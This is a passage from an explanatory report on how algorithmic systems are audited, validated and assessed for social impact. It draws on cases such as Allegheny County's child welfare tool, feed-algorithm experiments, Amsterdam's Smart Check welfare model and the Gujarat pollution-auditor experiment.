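The public record probably omits the cases where assessments mattered most, those that led a department to abandon a project. Canadian departments don't have to publish an assessment until a system is about to go into use, so a department that abandons a project after a first draft need not publish anything. It is unusual that outsiders know in detail why Amsterdam gave up its welfare model. If departments also had to list the projects they abandoned after an assessment and give their reasons, outsiders could begin to count how often assessments stopped projects.

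## Measuring effects on society after a system is in use

Once a system is running, researchers can use an impact evaluation to check whether the forecasts made before launch came true. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the system, called the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it. In the studies of Waymo's crashes, they used human drivers' crash rates as the estimate.

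Suppose women made up 40% of the supermarket chain's new staff in the year before it bought its hiring program and 44% in the year after. The program may have caused the rise, or the chain may have opened stores in areas where more women apply. If the share would have reached 46% without the program, the program lowered it by two percentage points even though the share went up.

### Three ways to estimate the counterfactual

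In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the system. The chain could draw lots among its 200 stores, use the program in 100 of them and let recruiters read every application in the rest. The two groups would then differ at the start only by luck, so the stores without the program would show what would have happened in the others without it. This assumes that using the program in one store doesn't affect the other stores. If people whom the program rejects then apply to a store without it, the comparison is biased.

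When nobody has drawn lots, researchers can compare the change among people affected by the system with the change in a control group:

effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the control group)

If a similar chain without the program went from 40% to 43% women over the same period, the estimated effect is 4 − 3 = 1 point. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning the two chains would have changed by the same amount if neither had bought the program. Researchers can check whether the chains moved together in earlier years, but that doesn't prove they would have continued to move together.

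A third method uses usage records to compare heavy users of a system with light users. To conclude that the system caused a difference between the groups, researchers must assume that the groups were otherwise alike, or that the analysis can adjust for every difference that matters. This is often implausible. For example, if heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may be more likely to use it heavily.

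### Why small effects need large samples

Researchers often measure an effect, d, in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's results vary. In an experiment with n people in each arm, or group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors:

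d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16/d²

Detecting an effect of 0.5 takes about 64 people per arm, an effect of 0.2 takes 400, and an effect of 0.05 takes 6,400. Halving the effect quadruples the sample needed. Researchers need fewer people if they adjust for what they already know about the participants. If earlier answers explain half of the variation in the outcome, half as many people are enough.

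An effect of 0.05 standard deviations is too small for most individuals to notice, but it can matter across a population. Suppose loneliness follows a bell curve and counts as severe when it is more than two standard deviations above the mean, so 2.28% of people are severely lonely. If a product used by 100 million people made each of them lonelier by 0.05 standard deviations, that share would rise to 2.56%, or about 280,000 more people. A trial with 500 people in each arm would fail to detect an effect of this size nearly nine times in ten.

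### Allegheny County's child welfare tool

The Ada Lovelace Institute's example of an impact evaluation concerns the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the tool in August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. The tool uses county records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest scores trigger a default recommendation to investigate, which a supervisor can override.

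In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children from before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 from after its full introduction.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated children whose cases led to further action, or to a new report within 60 days | 42.9% | 46.6% |
| Children not investigated who had no new report within 60 days | 85.0% | 84.3% |
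| Share of all reported children whom staff investigated | 48.2% | 46.2% |

The last row shows why the counterfactual matters. The share of children investigated fell by two percentage points, but it had already been falling before staff began using the tool. The evaluators used an interrupted time series, which extends the earlier trend and measures how far later months differ from it. They concluded that the tool and the policies introduced with it had largely halted the decline, so staff may have investigated more children than they would have without them.

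The size of the improvement in the first row also depends on the method. The unadjusted rise is 3.8 percentage points, and adjusting for differences between the children and households reduces it to 2.9. The time series shows an initial jump of 10.2 points, after which the share fell by about half a point a month.

An interrupted time series can isolate a tool's effect only if nothing else changed abruptly at the same time. When Allegheny County introduced its tool, it also stopped requiring home visits for some reports about children aged four to six and gave the staff who take calls a larger part in recommending what to do. The evaluation can't separate the tool's effects from the effects of these policies. It also measured what the agency did next, which is only indirect evidence of whether children were safer.

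A second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), covered an updated version of the tool and added a comparison with reports of abuse, which state law requires staff to investigate whatever the score. The share of children removed from their homes within 180 days of an investigated report fell by 2.7 percentage points for reports that the tool could influence and by 1.5 points for abuse reports. The difference, 1.2 points, is the estimated effect of the tool and its accompanying policies. However, the later period ran from October 2019 to March 2021, and the evaluators warn that the effect of COVID-19 is very hard to separate out. School closures, for example, may have changed reports of neglect and abuse by different amounts.

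*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines racial gaps in the same county. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child. The tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or roughly half. Investigation rates for the two groups had followed similar trends before the launch, which supports attributing the narrowing to the tool. Two of the three researchers disclosed in a 2023 draft of the study that they had built the tool under contract to the county.

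Randomised trials of similar tools avoid most of the doubts about timing. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran one with 4,681 participants, in which teams of social workers could see risk scores only for randomly chosen families. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group with scores, and a broader index of harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower. Hospital records are a better measure than the agency's own decisions because the social workers don't create them. But if the sample was split evenly, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would reach significance only about 40% of the time without further adjustment, so the index result needs to be replicated.

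*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) has since reported a trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Giving supervisors a score reduced later reports of maltreatment, with no evidence that it widened racial disparities. It also increased foster-care placements among the children at highest predicted risk. In the earlier trial, services for high-scoring children did not increase, and the benefit seemed to come from workers paying more attention to information that the score left out. Agencies can evidently use the same kind of score in different ways, so a county that buys one can't assume it will get either result.

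### What social media feeds do to political views

Most social media platforms use an algorithm to choose and order the posts each person sees. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks of summer 2023 on a randomly assigned feed, either the platform's algorithmic feed or one that showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. About three-quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching it on and switching it off.

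Turning on the algorithm shifted users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval: 0.04 to 0.21). Turning it off had no detectable effect on those views. Neither change affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

Gauthier and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those activists and continued after the algorithm was turned off. Alternatively, the people who had chosen the chronological feed may have been more open to influence. Reweighting the sample to match the two groups on age, education and similar traits did not remove the difference, but the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways.

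*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Guess and colleagues, reported an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, run with their owner, Meta, around the 2020 US election. Moving people to a chronological feed changed what they saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Many readers took this as evidence that feed algorithms matter little. If the X result applies to Facebook too, the experiment could have missed an effect the algorithm had already had on users' attitudes, because it only switched the algorithm off.

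Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in Facebook's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Meta had altered the control group's feed during the experiment, when it made 63 emergency changes to the news feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using a separate dataset, they estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the period after the election.

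A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had about 59. If the emergency changes had removed 24% of the untrustworthy posts that the ordinary algorithm would have shown, that algorithm would have shown 59/0.76, or about 78. This would be 22% fewer than in the chronological feed, about half the 41% reduction the experiment found. However, the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently, and the changes were in place for only part of the experiment. The criticism also applies more strongly to the finding about what people saw than to the finding about their attitudes.

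The study's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News. Meta said it had been open about the changes. Working without the platform avoids a conflict of interest, but X could still have changed its algorithm during the 2023 experiment without telling anyone.

Researchers can also test feeds that no platform offers. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), volunteers installed a browser extension that altered their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds using one of five algorithms, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. Three of the ten outcomes the researchers had named in advance changed significantly: polarisation, positive experiences on the platforms and time spent there. Mental health and support for political violence did not change significantly. The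 study indicates that a feed's design can affect polarisation, which the X experiment alone might lead a reader to doubt.

### Chatbots and wellbeing

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes one of the larger trials of chatbots and wellbeing, run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The researchers randomly gave each person a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and asked them to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants answered standard questions before and after the trial about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

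Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. At first, people using the voice versions seemed less lonely and dependent than those using text, but the difference shrank among the heaviest users. Across all versions, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it, and socialised less.

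That last result is the most alarming and has the weakest support. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the topic at random, but participants decided how long to talk. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. With about 327 people for each version, a simple comparison between two versions could reliably detect only effects of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, according to the 16/d² rule.

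A trial could answer the larger question by asking half its participants to stop using chatbots for a month. But some of them would use chatbots anyway, and people willing to stop may differ from those who depend on chatbots most.

### What developers' usage studies can show

Developers hold records of millions of conversations, far more than any trial can collect. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which also reports on the trial, describes how OpenAI used software to look for emotional content in more than three million conversations. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of this content. Researchers can readily find such people through usage records, whereas a trial with 1,000 participants might include them only by luck.

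Anthropic's Economic Index applies a similar method to work. It uses software to sort conversations with Anthropic's model Claude by the occupational task they resemble, so staff don't have to read them. The first report, in February 2025, classed 57% of use as helping a person with a task and 43% as doing the task for them. Repeating these measurements over time can show which kinds of work people are starting to hand over to AI, often well before government statistics do.

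Usage records can't show what happened to the work itself. If the index recorded a million requests for help with job advertisements, it still wouldn't show whether recruiters finished sooner, hired better people or lost their jobs. The records cover only one company's customers, who may not resemble other workers, and they end when the conversation does. Researchers could learn more by linking usage to employment or wage data by region, but they would need a control group and would have to assume parallel trends.

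Developers also choose which effects to report. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed developers and examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 post-release evaluations. Developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and had declined in areas such as bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But only developers can give authoritative information on such things as the origin of their training data or the labour behind content moderation, and those interviewed said these disclosures were often a low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

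Most of these topics concern a model's properties or the cost of building it. A developer could report on all of them without measuring any change in employment, loneliness or public debate.

### Effects that reach everyone at once

All of these methods need people whom the system has not affected. For some of the most important effects, there may be none.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs in a town where employers will interview 100 of them. Researchers give a randomly chosen half of the applicants an AI writing assistant. Of the 500 with the assistant, 60 (12%) get interviews, compared with 40 (8%) of the 500 without it. The experiment shows a gain of four percentage points, but the town still has only 100 interviews, so the assistant has moved ten of them from one group to the other. If everyone used it, the interview rate would be 10%, the same as if no one did.

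Feed experiments have the same weakness. As *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out, people with a chronological feed still see posts that others found through the algorithm and shared. The Facebook study therefore measured the effect of switching one person to a chronological feed while nearly everyone else kept the algorithmic one. If the whole platform switched, politicians and publishers might write different posts, and the effect could be larger or smaller than the one the study measured.

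One solution is to randomise whole towns, offering the writing assistant to nobody in some, half the applicants in others and everyone in the rest. Comparing towns would show whether total interviews rose, and comparing people without the assistant across towns would show how much they lost. But people in the same town resemble one another, so each adds less information. With 200 applicants per town and a correlation of 0.02 between them, the correction for dependent trials described earlier multiplies the required sample by about five. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations between two groups of towns would take about 32,000 people, or 160 towns, in each group.

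Hiring norms spread beyond individual towns. If most large employers use software to score applications, schools may teach pupils to write applications that score well, and small employers without the software will receive them too. Researchers could compare regions or industries that adopted the software at different times, but late adopters may already have changed in anticipation.

Effects on a national public debate are even harder to measure, because there is no second one to compare it with. Researchers can measure parts of the process, such as which posts an algorithm promotes and whether readers then follow the people who wrote them. To estimate the effect on the country from these parts, they need a model of how people influence one another, and two reasonable models may produce very different estimates.

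A company or government can more easily measure a system's effects on society if it introduces the system region by region, in random order. The regions still waiting serve as a control group for a few months, which may be enough to measure effects that appear quickly and stay mostly within a region. The company or government has to plan this rollout before launch, because no control group is left once every region has the system.

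## How the three practices differ, and what each misses

The supermarket chain's managers could order an audit, a safety validation and an impact assessment of the same hiring program and get a pass, a fail and a warning. All the assessors might be right, because they would have examined different things and judged them by different standards.

| | Algorithmic audit | Safety validation | Societal impact assessment |
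|---|---|---|---|
| **Object examined** | A system, or the organisation that runs it | A system in its operating conditions | A proposed or current use of a system, and the people and institutions around it |
| **Question** | Does it meet the stated criterion? | Are dangerous failures rare enough? | What will it do to people, and would an alternative be better? |
| **Timing** | Usually after launch, often yearly | Before launch, and again after major changes | Before the decision to build or buy, with later updates |
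| **Criterion** | A law, standard or claim | A tolerable failure rate or a capability threshold | Often a list of rights or harms to consider, sometimes a score |
| **Evidence** | Test results, records, interviews | Simulations, trials, attacks on safeguards, incident data | Forecasts, consultation, experience with similar systems |
| **Usual assessor** | An outside firm, regulator, researcher or journalist | The developer's engineers, sometimes with outside testers | The organisation that plans to use the system |
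| **Output** | A finding | An estimated failure rate or a safety case | A written forecast, with measures to reduce harm |
| **After a bad result** | Correction, a fine, a lawsuit or bad publicity | Repairs, narrower conditions of use or a delayed launch | Redesign, extra safeguards or cancellation, though often nothing obliges the organisation to act |

The results of the three practices also deserve different degrees of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that audits of frontier developers state a level of assurance, like the "limited" and higher "reasonable" levels used in other industries, so that readers know which assumptions are untested. Even a careful forecast of a system's effects on society could rarely justify the higher level.

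### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Few systems have been through all three kinds of check and left enough public evidence to compare the results. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which used five years of real decisions to audit a public employment service, notes that independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use are comparatively rare. Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, is an exception. The city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on its own data. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published the resulting investigation in June 2025.

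When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's screening. It wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them finding real errors, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It also hoped to keep people out of debt, because applicants who receive too much money have to pay it back, as Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains.

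The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. City staff then checked each flagged application and made the final decision.

The city's checks covered all three practices, although the city did not use these names. It audited the model for bias, using a chosen measure of fairness. It validated the model's performance, first on recent applications and then in a live pilot. For the impact assessment, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists analyses of data protection, human rights and ethics. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

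In March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, records three objections. The council thought that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. It also thought that processing applicants' personal data in this way was disproportionate to finding a small percentage of irregularities (it put fraudulent applications at about 3%). Finally, it objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

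The developers removed age and other variables that could lead to discrimination, then continued. This addressed one objection, but no improvement to the model could have resolved the complaint about proportionality, because even a perfectly accurate model would have processed every applicant's data to find a few errors.

### Measuring and correcting the bias

The city judged fairness by the false positive share, the proportion of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares this measure with three others for the first version of the model:

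| Measure | Calculation | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | all flags ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | wrong flags ÷ all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | wrong flags ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | wrong flags ÷ applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones by the city's measure, the false positive share, and 70% more often by the false positive rate. The measures differ because the false positive share also depends on how many people in each group could be wrongly flagged. Dividing one measure by the other shows that about 53% of the Dutch applicants in these data did not need investigating, compared with 40% of the non-Dutch. The city's measure therefore understated the extra risk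 to a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong. Among flagged applicants, the Dutch were more likely to have been flagged wrongly, so a different calculation pointed the other way, as in the COMPAS dispute.

The city tested this version on applications from 2021 and 2022, and the model wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people of Western nationality. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do before introducing such a model. The caseworkers, by contrast, had wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

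To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the statistical link between non-Western nationality and deserving investigation, including the part that came through characteristics correlated with nationality. The retrained model had almost the same false positive share for both groups.

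The correction substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could look fair to migrants as a whole and still discriminate against migrant women. Lighthouse Reports writes that reducing bias by one definition "will always" increase it by another. This is too strong, because equality on every measure at once is mathematically impossible, but a more accurate model can still improve on several.

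### The pilot and the decision to stop

Before the pilot, the city's tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still states that it treats groups more equally and selects applications better than staff do.

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 on nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations, not fewer, and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, a reversal of the earlier bias.

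The training data help explain the extra investigations. More than half of the past cases in them had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Suppose a model flags 70% of the applications that deserve investigation and 30% of the rest. Then 70% of its flags are right if half of all applications deserve investigation, but only about 15% are right if 7% do. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off could have fixed the excess flags, but it finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

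The city's account is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Part of the disagreement may come from what each side counted. For example, if caseworkers open 100 investigations and 55 find nothing, and a model opens 150 and 80 find nothing, the share of needless investigations falls from 55% to 53%, but 25 more people are needlessly investigated. Lighthouse Reports also notes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.

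The inconclusive verdict on bias is plausible for a pilot of this size. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, which is 22% more, the gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. If it wrongly flagged 20% of men and 24.4% of women, the gap would be about 2.1 standard errors, which is barely significant on its own and not significant after correcting for the eight demographic comparisons the journalists made. The pilot cast doubt on the model's fairness, but it may have been too small to establish how the model was biased.

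In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says discrimination can only really be determined after it has occurred. The first version of Smart Check is a partial counterexample, because the city found the system's bias in a test that affected nobody. The corrected version fits Weerts's point better.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 because the city could not be sure it would prevent unintentional discrimination. The team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

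Screening then went back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased, so bias alone is a weak reason to prefer the old method. The pilot's disappointing performance is a stronger reason, at least by the journalists' figures. If the model was no better than staff at finding errors and caused more investigations, it offered little benefit to weigh against the council's objections.

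### Passing one check and failing another

A system can comply with a law and still be unsafe. Suppose the supermarket chain's program gives a near-zero score to 5% of well-qualified men and 5% of well-qualified women because it can't read their scanned diplomas. If it treats the sexes alike in every other way, its impact ratio is 1.0, a perfect result in a New York City bias audit. But it fails 5% of well-qualified people, which is 500 times the chain's limit of one in 10,000.

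A system can also work reliably and still do social harm. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) contrasts two cases. In one, a woman could not get a job because a screening program had confused her with someone who had the same name and postcode and an alleged criminal offence on file. A more accurate program would have helped both her and the employer. In the other, the facial recognition company Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from social media without users' consent. More accurate matching would not have answered the public's objection, and might have strengthened it.

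Finally, a beneficial system can break a rule. De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Suppose the city did so and got money to 1,000 poor families, but searched their medical records without legal authority. A compliance audit would find a breach even though an impact evaluation would find a large benefit.

Rules can also conflict. SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, had its own legislation. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that this legislation did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and the right to privacy, as *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains. An auditor who had checked SyRI only against its own legislation could have passed it.

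Checks on single systems can all miss a problem that arises when systems interact. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that developers usually test for the uses they expect, and may not know which other systems theirs will interact with. Suppose a job website shows an advertisement to women at 85% of the rate for men, and the chain's program then puts forward female applicants at 85% of the rate for male applicants. Each system passes the 80% rule. If men and women who see the advertisement are equally likely to apply, the combined rate for women is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72% of the rate for men, which fails the rule.

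### Borderline cases

Contractors paid by a developer to attack a model's safeguards are doing second-party safety validation, because they are looking for dangerous failures and work for the developer. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) would count tests of resistance to attack among "safety and security audits", but under the narrower definition used here, such tests are an audit only if they check the model against a criterion. For example, the contract might require that no attack succeeds within 200 hours of expert work, and the testers would then report whether the model had met that requirement.

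A benchmark score is only a measurement. If a model answers 82% of a set of medical questions correctly, somebody has to set a pass mark before that result counts as a pass or a fail. The score also doesn't show how the model will perform with patients unless the test questions resemble the ones patients ask. The same score could serve as evidence in an audit, a safety validation or an impact assessment.

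A management-system certificate, such as one under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, is based on an audit of whether an organisation has suitable procedures for managing AI and follows them. The certificate gives some reason to expect better products, but the audit does not test any particular model. Amsterdam's experience shows the difference between assessing an organisation and testing a system. According to the city's formal reply, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the region's public audit office judged in October 2023 that the city's framework for managing algorithms paid enough attention to 49 of 61 relevant risks. The city stopped Smart Check the following month.

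It also matters whether an outsider wrote the standard. The German Marshall Fund describes a privacy assessment that measured Google against the company's own goals and suggested perfect compliance. During the same period, Google lost several court rulings, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

A large platform's systemic risk report under the Digital Services Act is a first-party impact assessment, because the company forecasts the harm its own service might do and describes how it will reduce that harm. The service is already running, so the report may also include measurements of past effects, but without a counterfactual these are not an impact evaluation. The yearly examination by an outside firm is a compliance audit.

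Despite its name, Facebook's "civil rights audit" was closer to a second-party impact assessment of a running service. The company commissioned it in 2018 from a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union and a lawyer. Their final report, in 2020, was severe and found that the company's decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump was a significant setback for civil rights. But according to the German Marshall Fund, the work did not follow any predetermined standard, and the company said it would not make every change the auditors called for.

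### One procedure or several

Mökander proposes combining these checks in a structured procedure that links tests of the technology, reviews of the organisation and evidence of the system's effects. Used alone, tests of a system's outputs can reveal discrimination but may not show its source, such as unrepresentative training data. A review of the company's procedures may find the source without showing whether anyone was harmed. Neither tracks the effects on users and society over time. Mökander argues that the combined procedure should have a clearly defined scope and standard, continue after launch, and be carried out by independent third parties.

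Other papers take similar views. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) argues that technical, legal and ethical checks complement one another and can be combined in a single audit. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* adds that the categories interact, since a problem in how people work with a system can cause a safety failure. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* favours continuous improvement over occasional inspections prompted by a failure or outside pressure.

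Smart Check supports part of this argument. Correcting the bias between nationalities made the model less fair to parents, so a change made in response to one check is a reason to repeat the others. The checks can also share evidence, since the same counts of right and wrong flags for each group could be used to audit bias, estimate the failure rate and forecast how many people would be investigated needlessly.

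One argument for keeping the practices separate is that they require different skills. Someone who can estimate the probability of a rare failure may know little about discrimination law or how to interview welfare recipients. A single firm could hire all these specialists, but its client would find it hard to judge the quality of each part of the work.

The practices also have different deadlines. If managers wait for one complete report, the forecast will arrive too late to affect the purchase. If they commission it early, the report will have to rely on guesses about how the system performs, because there will be no working version to test.

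The most important difference is who has the authority to decide. Engineers and auditors lack the standing to decide alone how many wrong flags a city should accept to catch more errors, just as they lack the standing to choose a fairness measure alone. Combining the results into one verdict can also hide a bad result on one question behind a good result on another. A city might average high marks for accuracy and documentation with a low mark for proportionality and call the system acceptable, even though the people subject to it had objected to the whole idea.

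There is little direct evidence on which arrangement works better. Mökander wrote in 2023 that empirical research had not yet substantiated claims about either the strengths or the limits of AI auditing. The most defensible arrangement is for assessors to share data and repeat their work when the system changes, but to reach a separate verdict on each question.

Someone with the power to cancel the project must then respond to every answer. Amsterdam handled this part badly. The Participation Council advised stopping in March 2022, but the elected city council heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, felt that the council "was being informed" and not asked to vote. The audit office later recommended that the city's executive itself decide questions about the fairness of algorithms. In its reply, the city accepted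 this and promised that high-risk algorithms would go to the executive for approval.

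## Independence, access and payment

Most people who rely on an assessment can't repeat it. The supermarket chain's managers could read an audit of the vendor's hiring program, but they would not have the data or the skills to redo it. To decide how much to trust it, they would need to know who chose and paid the auditor, what the auditor could examine, and whether the auditor was free to publish unfavorable findings.

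### The case against choosing your own auditor

Companies choose and pay their own auditors under New York City's hiring law and the EU's Digital Services Act. Frontier developers will do the same in Illinois, although the fee there may not depend on the result. The argument against this arrangement has four premises: payment affects what auditors find, buyers prefer lenient auditors, reputation and legal liability don't correct the problem, and workable alternatives exist.

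Payment can affect an auditor's findings even when no one lies. For example, an auditor in Illinois may have to decide whether a developer that skipped one of ten promised tests has "substantially complied". If the auditor's contract is up for renewal, the auditor has a reason to say yes. One report can involve dozens of such judgements.

Buyers' preferences can distort audit results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose two firms each audit 100 companies a year. One interprets an unclear law strictly and fails 40% of its clients, while the other interprets it loosely and fails 10%. Each year, every client that fails switches to the other firm. After one year, the strict firm has 70 clients and the lenient firm has 130. The numbers eventually settle at 40 and 160, and the overall failure rate falls from 25% to 16%, although neither firm has changed its standards and no company has improved.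 The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent what it calls "evaluator shopping".

Leniency can damage an auditor's reputation only if people find out about it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had hidden enormous debts, and the risk of such a collapse had not prevented the failure. Feedback is even weaker in AI safety, because an auditor who overlooks a 5% chance of a catastrophe will still appear to have been right 19 times out of 20. Lawsuits have a similar limitation, because an injured person would have to show that the auditor was careless and that this contributed to the harm, often without seeing the confidential evidence.

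Some evaluators publish unwelcome findings. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access later in the year. This counts against the claim that reputation never works, but it is one case, involving a non-profit known for candour and a company that advertises its concern for safety.

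### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best test of this argument comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to run a two-year experiment on 473 plants, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

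The researchers randomly chose 240 plants to stay in the usual system, in which each plant picked its auditor and negotiated the fee. For the other 233, they made several changes at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians then repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

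Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance, and the new system cut such false passes by about 80%. The same auditing firms reported more truthfully under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

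The plants also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants in the usual system, and the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters. This evidence is unusually strong because few studies of auditing measure its effect on the harm it is supposed to reduce.

The experiment strongly supports the claim that auditors' incentives affect their findings, and it shows that an alternative can work. It can't show how much of the improvement came from payment, because every plant in the new system got all the changes together. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal. If each reading has a one in five chance of being checked again, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of them will be checked. A regulator that changed who paid the auditors but never checked their work might get a much smaller effect.

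### Would it work for AI?

New York City's bias audits closely resemble the Gujarat audits. There are many employers and several auditors, and a second person can recalculate the results from the same data. The city could assign auditors at random, pay them from fees collected from employers, and recheck a sample of impact ratios. When the State Comptroller's staff rechecked audits, they found problems the city had missed.

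Evaluators' accuracy is harder to check for frontier AI than for chimney emissions, which a technician can measure again with a second probe. No instrument measures the true probability that a model will help someone build a weapon. Two competent evaluators could study the same evidence and disagree, so paying them for accuracy would require some other way of finding out who was right. Regulators could give evaluators models with planted flaws and pay them according to how many they found, but this would reward skill at finding planted flaws, which may differ from real ones.

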